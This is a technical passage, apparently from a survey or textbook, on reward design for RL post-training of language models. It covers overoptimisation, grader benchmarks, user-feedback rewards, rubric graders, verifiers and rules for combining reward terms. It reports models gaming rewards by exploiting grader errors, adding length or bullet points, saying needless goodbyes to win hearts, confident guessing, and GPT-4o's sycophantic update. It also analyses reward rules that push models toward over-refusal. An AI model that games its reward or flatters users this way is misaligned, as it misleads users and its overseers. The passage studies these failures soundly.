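A response can earn a high score because it is good or because it exploits the reward model's mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the balance shifts as training continues. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced them and defined the "gold" reward. The researchers used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

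The proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold reward:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β log d)

α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors erode it. This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for RL. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5 and has lost all its gains by d = 5.

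For the gold reward to fall, the proxy's errors must be systematic or become worse as the policy moves into unfamiliar text. Random noise would not explain the fall. If the proxy equalled the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold reward, half of any increase in the proxy score would be real on average, so the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but never decline.

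Larger proxy reward models and more training data raised the peak gold reward, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Adding a KL penalty acted only like stopping training earlier, which is not the benefit usually claimed for it. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

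They found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The argument treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy within K of its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information. Separately, M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M normal draws exceeds the mean by no more than about σ√(2 log 2M). The smaller limit applies. It follows that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the dataset, and that data has sharply diminishing returns. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises √log M by just 12%.

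Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained only 57%. The evidence that peak reward grows slowly with M is therefore stronger than the evidence for √log M specifically. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. These tests selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model, so the rule still needs testing with RL and with human preferences.

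### Reward-model benchmarks and the trained policy

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, meaning the share of test cases in which it scores the best response highest. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced one such benchmark and found that accuracy was a good guide to how well a reward model worked in best-of-n sampling. In RL, high accuracy was necessary for good results but not sufficient, because the results also depended on the training set-up.

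*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward model's accuracy can be a very poor guide to how well it trains a policy. The paper studies generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before naming the better response. Two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. The team used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. Performance on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the grader but collapsed with RRM-32B.

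A grader can choose the better reply for a bad reason. In one example, a user describes freezing during a presentation. The grader correctly picks the more sympathetic reply, but justifies its choice by the reply's bullet points. A policy trained on such judgements can earn reward by adding bullet points. On one benchmark, the stated reasons were unsound for 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. These rates partly measure agreement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the graders' reasons matched them. When Lai and colleagues trained graders to match reference reasons as well as make correct choices, the policies trained with those graders improved.

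Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally, although some do little damage in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) introduces a measure that weights each error by its likely harm to RL. Across three model families, it usually tracked the quality of the trained model better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores mainly by making responses longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much steadier. Benchmark accuracy broadly followed reward-model quality there, but the higher-scoring reward model did not always produce the better policy.

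More specific benchmarks may better predict downstream results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models respect individual users' preferences, reports a much higher correlation with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks. The evidence still supports using benchmarks to reject weak reward models and a trial training run to choose among the strong ones.

### User reactions as reward

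Paid annotators follow guidelines that may not match what users want. Users' own reactions are cheap and plentiful, and Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used one of them, the heart emoji, to train Meta's assistant. Users attach a heart to about 0.1% of the assistant's messages. A classifier trained on a million examples estimated the probability that a response would receive one. Across ten versions of the assistant, the classifier's average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in the actual rate of hearts.

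The team then added this prediction to the existing helpfulness and safety rewards and compared the resulting models on at least a million prompts each from live traffic. A small weight on hearts raised their rate by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%, to about 0.13% of messages. Scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% and 16%, respectively.

The model with the larger weight also began to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes turn after turn. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often react at the end of a pleasant conversation. The classifier learned this correlation, even though saying goodbye did not make the conversation pleasant. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before.

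This kind of reward also discourages caution. The classifier gave low scores to some valid refusals, since users seldom like them. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. The classifier was also poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, so using it as a reward would probably favour a cheerful guess over "I don't know", though Han and colleagues did not test abstention.

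A similar reward contributed to a failure in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It told users what they wanted to hear, and even endorsed their anger and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

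The checks before release did not stop the update. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. However, a trial that measures whether users like a model is unlikely to reveal that it has learned to seek their approval. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. OpenAI's account does not separate the effects of the changes, so we cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

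### Graders with written rubrics

Many tasks have no single correct answer, but an expert can list what a good answer should contain. For such tasks, *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes rubrics, checklists of weighted criteria for each prompt, as increasingly the default. A language model reads the response and judges each criterion separately. In a simple version, the reward is

r = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

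where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for urging the user to seek emergency care, 3 for explaining possible causes and 2 for admitting that a chatbot cannot diagnose the problem. A response that omits only the causes earns 7 of the 10 points, for a score of 0.7, and one that omits only the admission scores 0.8. By choosing these points, the rubric's author decides, perhaps unintentionally, how much caution counts toward the reward. If a rubric gives no points for admitting uncertainty, training on it does not encourage the model to do so. OpenAI's rule-based safety rewards apply a similar method to refusals.

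Written criteria make the reward easier to inspect, but the policy still learns to satisfy the grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the grader used in training with a reference panel. When the grader was weak, its scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off, and the policy increasingly exploited the grader's mistakes. The same pattern appeared on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. This resembles the over-optimisation of preference models, except that the panel's scores did not fall here. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* reports that language-model graders can also favour text from their own model family or responses in a particular position.

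Compute is another limit, because the grader must generate text for every response in every group. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on training models to act as agents, identifies grading as a main bottleneck in scaling rubric-based RL. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* removes the grader from training. The model sees the rubric while acting as its own teacher, then learns to respond the same way without it.

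### Verifiers

A rule-based verifier takes little compute and is consistent, but it may reject a correct mathematical answer written in a form its rules do not cover, such as √8 when the reference answer is 2√2. A model-based verifier uses a language model to check whether the two answers are equivalent.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared the two kinds of verifier by training models with each. Either kind worked on competition problems, where most answers are plain numbers. A strong model-based verifier was highly important when the answers were harder to check.

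The effect of a verifier's errors depends on whether they are random. Suppose it accepts a fraction f of wrong answers and rejects a fraction g of correct ones, regardless of how the model writes them. If the policy is correct with probability p, its average reward is

f + (1 − f − g) · p

If a verifier accepts a fraction f of wrong answers and rejects a fraction g of correct ones, a more accurate policy still earns more reward on average as long as f + g is less than 1. With f = 0.1 and g = 0.2, the average reward rises from 0.1 for a policy that is always wrong to 0.8 for one that is always right. This helps explain how post-training could be robust to erroneous rewards, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues. This relationship fails when the verifier's errors depend on something the policy can change, such as the format of the answer, because RL can then increase the reward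 without increasing accuracy. If wrong answers lose points, each false rejection also penalises a correct answer, which makes "I don't know" more attractive than it should be.

### Matching sources to tasks

No single source works for everything that a general assistant does. The table compares their costs, coverage and typical errors.

| Source | Cost | Coverage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
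| Preference reward model | Expensive labels, then cheap scoring | Any prompt resembling its training data | Rewards length, layout or needless caution |
| User reactions | Cheap labels and cheap scoring | Conversations that users react to | Rewards agreeable or cheerful responses |
| Rubric grader | Expert criteria, then costly scoring | Tasks for which someone can list criteria | Misses what the rubric omits or accepts superficial compliance |
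| Rule-based verifier | Usually very cheap scoring | Known answers, tests and fixed rules | Rejects correct answers in unexpected forms |
| Model-based verifier | Costlier scoring than simple rules | Known answers in varied forms | Misjudges whether two answers are equivalent |

The technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese developer StepFun, describes how the source of reward varies by task. Rule-based checkers score logic, instruction following and code. Model-based verifiers score science and mathematics, where they outperformed a standard rule-based checker by an average of 2% in a trial of 450 training steps. For tasks without a verifiable answer, a generative reward model compares each response with a fixed reference and estimates the probability that the response is better. For web searches, a language model checks whether the response names the right entities. For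 research reports, another language model applies a rubric and marks each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied.

StepFun also checks the reasoning of its generative reward model. In a trial of 200 training steps, this check improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark. Lai and colleagues, several of whom work at StepFun, recommend a similar check.

*GLM-5* (2026), from another Chinese developer, describes a similar mixture for general conversation, combining rules, reward models that output a score and generative reward models. According to the paper, rules are precise but narrow, while generative reward models are harder to exploit but less consistent from one judgement to the next. The developers also include human-written responses to guide the model's style.

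These sources produce different kinds of numbers. A verifier gives 0 or 1, StepFun's comparison gives a probability, and a Bradley–Terry score has no fixed zero. *AgentOmnia* converts both its rule-based and its rubric-based rewards to 0 or 1. This puts them on one scale, but a response that barely passes gets the same reward as an excellent one.

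## Combining and weighting several reward terms

A developer who scores responses for correctness, safety and length has to combine those scores into one advantage per response. The rule for combining them determines whether a good score on one term can offset a bad score on another. Together with the normalisation, it also determines how much each term affects training, which can differ greatly from the weight the developer assigned.

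### Four ways to merge two terms

Suppose a user asks a question about medication that carries some risk. One response answers in full and gets a helpfulness score h of 1 and a safety score s of 0.2. Another leaves out the dangerous details and gets h = 0.6 and s = 1. The table shows each response's combined score under four rules.

| Rule | Reward | Full answer | Partial answer |
|---|---|---|---|
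| Weighted sum | 0.5h + 0.5s | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Gate | h if s ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Product | h · s | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Constraint, λ = 0.25 | h + λ(s − 0.8) | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Constraint, λ = 1 | h + λ(s − 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A weighted sum lets helpfulness make up for lost safety at a fixed rate. For example, a full answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while a partial answer scores 0.6 and 1. With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on safety, the full answer's reward is 0.2 + 0.8w and the partial answer's is 1 − 0.4w, so the full answer gets the higher reward once w exceeds two thirds.

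A gate counts one reward term only if another passes a threshold. For example, helpfulness might count only if the safety score is at least 0.5, so a response can't make up for failing on safety by being more helpful. But every response that fails the gate earns the same reward, so a response with a safety score of 0.49 does no better than one with a score of 0.

Multiplying helpfulness and safety scores combines them without a cut-off. An extra 0.1 of helpfulness adds 0.1 to the reward when safety is 1, but only 0.02 when safety is 0.2. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which a later section covers, uses a product of this kind. Both scores need a meaningful zero, so raw Bradley–Terry scores are unsuitable. The scores also must not be negative, since two negative scores would multiply to a positive reward.

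A flat refusal has helpfulness 0 and safety 1. The equal-weight sum gives it 0.5, close to the full answer's 0.6. The gate and the product give it 0, the same as a fully harmful response, so neither rule favors refusing over the harmful response unless the grader credits the refusal with some helpfulness, for instance for suggesting a safer alternative.

With a constraint, the developer sets a limit on one reward term, and training searches for the weight that meets it. In the example, training maximises average helpfulness while keeping average safety at 0.8 or higher. The reward at any moment is an ordinary weighted sum, in which the multiplier λ sets the weight on safety. The training code raises λ when average safety is below 0.8 and lowers it when average safety is above 0.8. The two responses receive equal reward at λ = 0.5.

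The limit applies to the average, so a single response can still violate it. If the policy could write only these two responses, the best permitted mixture would use the full answer, which has a safety score of 0.2, 25% of the time. Average safety would then be 0.8 and average helpfulness 0.7.

### Llama 2's switch and Safe RLHF's constraint

The helpfulness (Rₕ) and safety (Rₛ) reward models for Llama 2, released in 2023, both gave scores between 0 and 1. Meta combined them with a kind of gate:

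R = Rₛ if the prompt is tagged as risky or Rₛ < 0.15

R = Rₕ otherwise

Meta then applied the logit function, log(R / (1 − R)), and rescaled the results to balance them against the KL penalty. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but this threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses, so the tags on risky prompts were very important.

Under this rule, the full answer about medication would win 1 to 0.6 on an untagged prompt, because its safety score of 0.2 just passes the threshold. On a tagged prompt, it would lose 0.2 to 1. Helpfulness does not count on tagged prompts, so a refusal with a safety score of 0.99 beats a useful, careful answer with a score of 0.97. A developer who tags too many harmless prompts would therefore encourage over-refusal.

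The switch can also give the less safe of two responses the higher reward, because their rewards can come from different models. On an untagged prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.14 receives that score as its reward, while a response with a safety score of 0.16 and a helpfulness score of 0.05 receives its helpfulness score.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used a constraint. They asked annotators to rank pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label each response as safe or unsafe. Annotators agreed with one another more often on these separate questions (69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety) than on a single overall preference (62%). The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm.

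Dai and colleagues used safety labels to fix the zero point of the cost scale, which comparisons alone cannot do. They added a term to the cost model's loss that pushes the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. A limit on the cost is then meaningful because zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe responses.

Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Because RL cannot easily guarantee this, the researchers limited the average:

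maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

The number d is a safety margin. Training alternates between improving the policy on E[R] − λ(E[C] + d) and updating the multiplier:

log λ ← log λ + α · λ · (E[C] + d)

With λ = 1, a step size α of 0.04 and an average cost 2 above the limit, one update raises λ by about 8%. The margin was 0 in the first round of training and 3 in the next two, so later models had to be well inside the safe region on average. Very low costs on ordinary prompts can still offset harmful responses to a few dangerous prompts.

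Annotators labelled 53% of responses from the starting model, the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, as harmful. After three rounds, that share fell to 2.5%. Human judges also preferred the final model for helpfulness. The multiplier accounts for only part of these gains, since the later rounds also added new preference data and new prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier more directly by comparing it with fixed weights. They trained models on R − νC with seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Values of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 did better, but still did worse than the adaptive multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge. However, they tested no values between 2 and 5, and under ideal optimisation a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier would produce an equally good policy.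 The practical benefit of the constraint is that developers don't have to find that weight by trial and error.

### Effective weights

The weights in a weighted sum of rewards may not have the effect they appear to have, because GRPO's normalisation removes some of the information they were supposed to carry.

Let wₖ be the weight of term k and σₖ the term's standard deviation among the responses to one prompt. Let σ be the standard deviation of the weighted total. The advantage of response i is then

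Aᵢ = Σₖ (wₖσₖ / σ) · zₖᵢ

where zₖᵢ is the response's standardised score on term k, meaning its distance from the group's mean in units of σₖ. The effective weight of a term is therefore wₖσₖ/σ, not wₖ.

If four responses have correctness scores of 3, 3, −3 and −3 and formatting scores of 1, 0, 1 and 0, the standard deviations are 3 and 0.5. With equal nominal weights, the effective weights are 0.99 for correctness and 0.16 for formatting. If all four responses were equally safe, a safety term would have an effective weight of zero even with a nominal weight of 100.

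The size of a penalty can disappear completely. Consider a group in which the total reward takes only two values, a and b, with a > b, and let q be the share of responses that earn a. Then

mean = b + q(a − b)

standard deviation = (a − b) · √(q(1 − q))

A response that earns a lies (1 − q)(a − b) above the mean, and one that earns b lies q(a − b) below it. Dividing both distances by the standard deviation gives

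advantage for a = √((1 − q)/q)

advantage for b = −√(q/(1 − q))

The gap a − b has cancelled, so the advantages depend only on the proportions. In the earlier example with two correct answers out of eight, the advantages stay at +1.73 and −0.58 whether a wrong answer earns 0, −1 or −100. (Many implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which matters only when the gap is tiny as well.)

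The same cancellation affects the balance between the reward and the KL anchor. In the ideal anchored solution, doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β, but in GRPO with a separate KL penalty it has no effect, because the standard deviation that divides the rewards doubles too. When a group contains three or more different rewards, normalization preserves the ratios between the gaps, so a larger penalty term in the reward can still change the update.

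Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, that GRPO's normalization can give a response that satisfies two reward terms no more credit than one that satisfies a single term. Suppose each group has two responses and the reward has two terms, each worth 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1 in one group and 0 and 2 in another, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 in both. (These figures use the standard deviation that divides by n − 1; the version used above gives −1 and +1.)

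### Normalising each term separately

The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose, GDPO, standardises each term within the group before adding the terms together:

Aᵢ = Σₖ wₖ · (rₖᵢ − mean(rₖ)) / std(rₖ)

A final normalisation across the batch keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds reward terms. Before that step, reward totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, and totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and +1.41.

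GDPO also gives more credit for rarer successes. Suppose only the first of four responses is correct, and only the second and third have the right format. The total rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, +0.58. GDPO gives +0.73 to the correct response and +0.42 to each of the two well-formatted ones.

Normalising each term separately doesn't recover every lost distinction. In one of the paper's examples, three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on the first term and 0, 0 and 1 on the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO provides no learning signal. Liu and colleagues note that each standardised term is non-zero, but with equal weights the two terms cancel, so GDPO's sum is also zero.

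The cancellation proof now applies to each two-valued term separately, so raising the penalty for bad formatting from 1 to 10 in the raw score has no effect. To make formatting count for more, the developer has to raise wₖ, the weight that multiplies the standardised term in the formula.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on tool calling, in which a model must choose a program and supply its inputs. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The figures below are averages over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

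| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the size of the gap between rewards count again, but the model trained this way never produced the required format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, but a more specific reason may be that the two rewards have different scales. When all responses to a prompt are equally correct, only formatting varies, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges that small difference to the same scale as a large one. Without the division, the update from such a group is small compared with the update from a group whose correctness scores differ by several points, so formatting hardly affects training.

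Differences in scale may also explain part of GDPO's advantage over GRPO. The experiment compared the methods with equal nominal weights on the two rewards, but the correctness reward had six times the range of the formatting reward. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the gain would have come from putting both rewards on the same scale.

### Easy terms and hard terms

A second problem is that some terms are much easier to satisfy than others, and normalising each term separately, as GDPO does, does not solve it. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Before training, the model solved 55.4% of problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, and exceeded the limit in 85.6% of its responses. Training with GDPO cut over-long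 responses to 0.2%, but accuracy fell to 53.1%.

A natural response is to lower the weight on the length reward. The researchers tried this and also tried a gate that rewarded brevity only when the answer was correct. The table shows the AIME results with GDPO.

| Length weight | Accuracy, no gate | Over-long, no gate | Accuracy, gate | Over-long, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
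| 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Halving the weight of the length reward changed little. With GRPO, the share of over-long responses went from 2.1% to 2.3%. This is probably partly because GRPO normalises the total reward, which can cancel the weight. When all 16 responses to a hard problem are wrong, their totals are either 0 or the length weight, so normalisation removes the effect of the weight's size and training favours short wrong answers as strongly as before. GDPO applies the weight after normalising, so its result needs another explanation. The length limit may be so easy to learn that a weak incentive is enough. In runs with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 of 500 training steps, while correctness at first declined.

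The gate removes the incentive to write short wrong answers. If every answer to a problem is wrong, every reward is 0 and the group has no effect. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7% at full weight, but more responses were over-long. The size of this gain is uncertain because the test has only 30 problems, so 4.6 percentage points amount to between one and two of them. Across five mathematics tests, average accuracy rose from 68.8% to 70.4%, and the average share of over-long responses rose from 0.2% to 4.9%.

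Liu and colleagues conclude that reward weights have more predictable effects once the gate is in place. This seems right for GRPO, where the share of over-long AIME responses rose steadily from 29% to 51% as the weight fell from 1 to 0.25. With GDPO, almost all of the change came between weights of 1 and 0.75.

A length bonus that isn't gated on correctness can also change how often a model abstains. "I don't know" is short enough to earn the whole bonus. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, brevity earns 0.5, and a serious attempt would be too long to earn the bonus. Abstaining then has a higher expected reward than attempting any problem the model has less than a 50% chance of solving. A developer might mistake the resulting abstentions for honesty. If only correct answers can earn the bonus, abstaining earns nothing.

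Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, found that weights can fail to steer training even when all the terms share a scale. They trained models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Software scored each valid diagram from 0 to 1 for syntax (whether it obeys the notation's rules), readability (whether it is simple enough to follow) and fidelity (whether it matches a reference diagram). The reward was a weighted average of the three scores, or −1 for an invalid diagram. The training method, GSPO, standardises rewards within a group, as GRPO does.

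| Weights for syntax, readability, fidelity | Llama 3.1 8B: syntax | Llama: readability | Llama: fidelity | Qwen 2.5 14B: syntax | Qwen: readability | Qwen: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1:1 | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 |
| 3:1:1 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 |
| 1:3:1 | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 |
| 1:1:3 | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 |

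For Llama, tripling the weight of any term lowered the score on that term. For Qwen, extra weight on readability raised the readability score but lowered the syntax score. Extra weight on syntax made no significant difference, and extra weight on fidelity slightly reduced fidelity. Rombach and colleagues suggest that the model's diagrams for a given description differed too little on the emphasised term to provide a clear signal. They also note that readability is the easiest term to improve, because a simpler diagram nearly always scores higher.

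The study recommends equal weights as the default, but its results suggest that chance played a large part in the scores. It tested two mathematically identical implementations of the equal-weight reward. Starting from the same SFT model, Llama reached a syntax score of 0.926 with one and 0.869 with the other. When training started from a Llama model without SFT on process diagrams, the scores were 0.664 and 0.839, so equal weights led to a collapse as deep as the one under 3:1:1. The study provides stronger evidence that weights are an unreliable way to steer training than that equal weights are best.

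When Rombach and colleagues changed the penalty for invalid diagrams from −1 to 0, Qwen still produced valid diagrams almost every time, but it unexpectedly converged on one simple template for nearly all of them. The readability score rose to 0.964 and the syntax score fell to 0.750. The researchers think the penalty had preserved variety by forcing the model to find a valid structure for each description.

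Another possibility is that a harsh penalty weakened the incentive to produce slightly simpler diagrams, because the outlier it creates enlarges the standard deviation used in normalisation. Suppose three valid diagrams score 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84 and a fourth is invalid. The difference in advantage between the best and worst valid diagrams is 0.11 if the invalid one receives 0, but only 0.05 if it receives −1.

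### Adaptive weights

The right balance between terms can change as the model learns, and several methods from 2026 adjust the weights during training. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness of GDPO. Once a model has mastered a term, the remaining differences between scores on that term may be mostly noise, but dividing by their tiny standard deviation makes them as large as real differences on a harder term. In one example, fluctuations of 0.05 become standardised scores of 1.41.

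Their method, stage-aware weighting, measures each term's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean over the batch. Each term's weight is its share of the total:

wₖ = CVₖ / Σⱼ CVⱼ

When reward terms are weighted by their coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean), a term worth 0 or 1 that a share p of responses satisfy has a coefficient of √((1 − p)/p). The coefficient is 3 when 10% of responses succeed and 0.33 when 90% do, so terms the model rarely satisfies get more weight.

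The improvements were small. On tool calling, stage-aware weighting raised GDPO's accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 35.6% to 36.6% with a 3-billion-parameter model. On summaries, scores out of 20 rose from 18.80 to 19.07. The method adds less than 3% to training time, while a rival method that compares the terms' gradients added more than 150%. He and colleagues tested it with only two terms at a time, and they warn that adding a constant to a reward changes its coefficient of variation.

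Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use the distance from the maximum instead. If mₖ is how far the average score has risen from the term's minimum towards its maximum, as a fraction, then the weight becomes

wₖ · (1 − mₖ)^γ

and multiplies the separately standardised term. With γ = 0, this is GDPO. Larger values of γ move weight more sharply away from nearly mastered terms.

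The change can reverse the direction in which a response pushes the policy. Suppose a wrong but well-formatted answer has a standardised score of +1.5 for format and −1 for correctness, with equal initial weights. GDPO gives it +0.5 and makes it more likely. If format is at 90% of its maximum and correctness at 50%, then γ = 1 gives 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.35, and the answer becomes less likely. Wang and colleagues derive the exact point at which the sign changes:

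γ⋆ = log(w₁A₁ / (w₂|A₂|)) / log((1 − m₂)/(1 − m₁))

Here A₁ is the positive score on the term the model is closer to mastering, and A₂ is the negative score on the other. In the example, γ⋆ is about 0.25. On mathematics, the method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, though each configuration was trained only once.

Both methods are risky when one of the terms is safety. Suppose 99% of responses are safe and 30% are correct. Stage-aware weighting would give safety about 6% of the weight, and Wang and colleagues' rule, with γ = 1 and equal initial weights, would give it about 1.4%. But the remaining 1% of responses may include the most serious harms. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee the model will keep its earlier gains. Safe RLHF's multiplier also falls when the model is safe enough, but it rises whenever the average cost exceeds a limit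 chosen by the developer.

Another approach sets weights according to how reliable each term seems. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. For each rule they computed the entropy H of its ratings, which is low when most ratings are the same and high when they are spread evenly over the scale. Ratings on higher-entropy rules agreed less often with human preferences (correlations of −0.96 and −0.84 on two datasets). The method therefore makes each rule's weight proportional to exp(−H/τ), with τ = 2 by default.

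The resulting reward model ranked 88.5% of the safety pairs in the RewardBench benchmark correctly, compared with 85.5% for equal weights. Accuracy rose most on one of the five subsets, from 79.4% to 91.9%. Li and colleagues did not train a policy with the reward model.

Entropy also doesn't necessarily track accuracy. A rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy, so it gets the largest possible weight even though it distinguishes nothing. A two-point rule that rates every preferred response 1 and every rejected one 0 is always right, but it has the highest entropy a two-point scale allows. The correlation was found for these ten rules, and a developer with different rules would need to check it again. A developer who has human labels for that check can also use them to measure each rule's accuracy directly.

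### Choosing a rule

A weighted sum works best when the developer would accept less of one quality for more of another, such as less thoroughness for more brevity in a correct answer. The terms need similar spreads within a group, or must be normalised separately if their scales differ.

If one quality is worthless without another, a gate is better than a weighted sum because it rewards the first only when the second is present. For example, brevity has no value in a wrong solution, nor does readability in an invalid diagram. The gate needs an accurate check, because a response that wrongly passes gets the full reward. The model must also pass often enough to learn. If 5% of responses pass, only about a third of groups of eight contain at least one that does, and the other groups may provide no signal. More SFT or partial credit for near misses can help then.

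Multiplying two graded reward terms makes sense when a high score on one should not make up for a low score on the other, especially when any threshold would be arbitrary. The product still gives some credit for small improvements to an unsafe response. Because it is very sensitive to scores near zero, an unreliable safety grader can eliminate the reward for a good answer.

A constraint is the most direct way to express a required rate, such as keeping harmful responses below 1%. The constrained score must then measure actual violations or have a meaningful zero point. Setting separate limits for different kinds of request prevents low violation rates on easy prompts from offsetting high rates on dangerous ones. When even a single failure is unacceptable, a gate on each response fits the requirement better than a limit on the average, though it only makes failures less likely.

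Adaptive weights are most useful for terms such as format, which the model soon masters and which then mainly add noise. For a safety term, a developer could set a minimum weight. Under any of these rules, recording each term's effective weight, wₖσₖ/σ, during GRPO training is useful because a value close to zero shows, long before the final evaluation, that the term has stopped influencing the model.

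## Penalising wrong answers more than abstentions

A reward for factual questions has to score correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Many rewards give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring helps to explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for one researcher's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

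Under a two-valued reward, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Some answer always has such a chance, so abstaining is never the best response, however little the model knows. If a question asks for a day of the year, even a random guess is right about once in 365 attempts. Search tools do not remove the problem, because guessing still has the higher expected score when the search finds nothing. This incentive would also explain why models abstained less after standard RL in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*.

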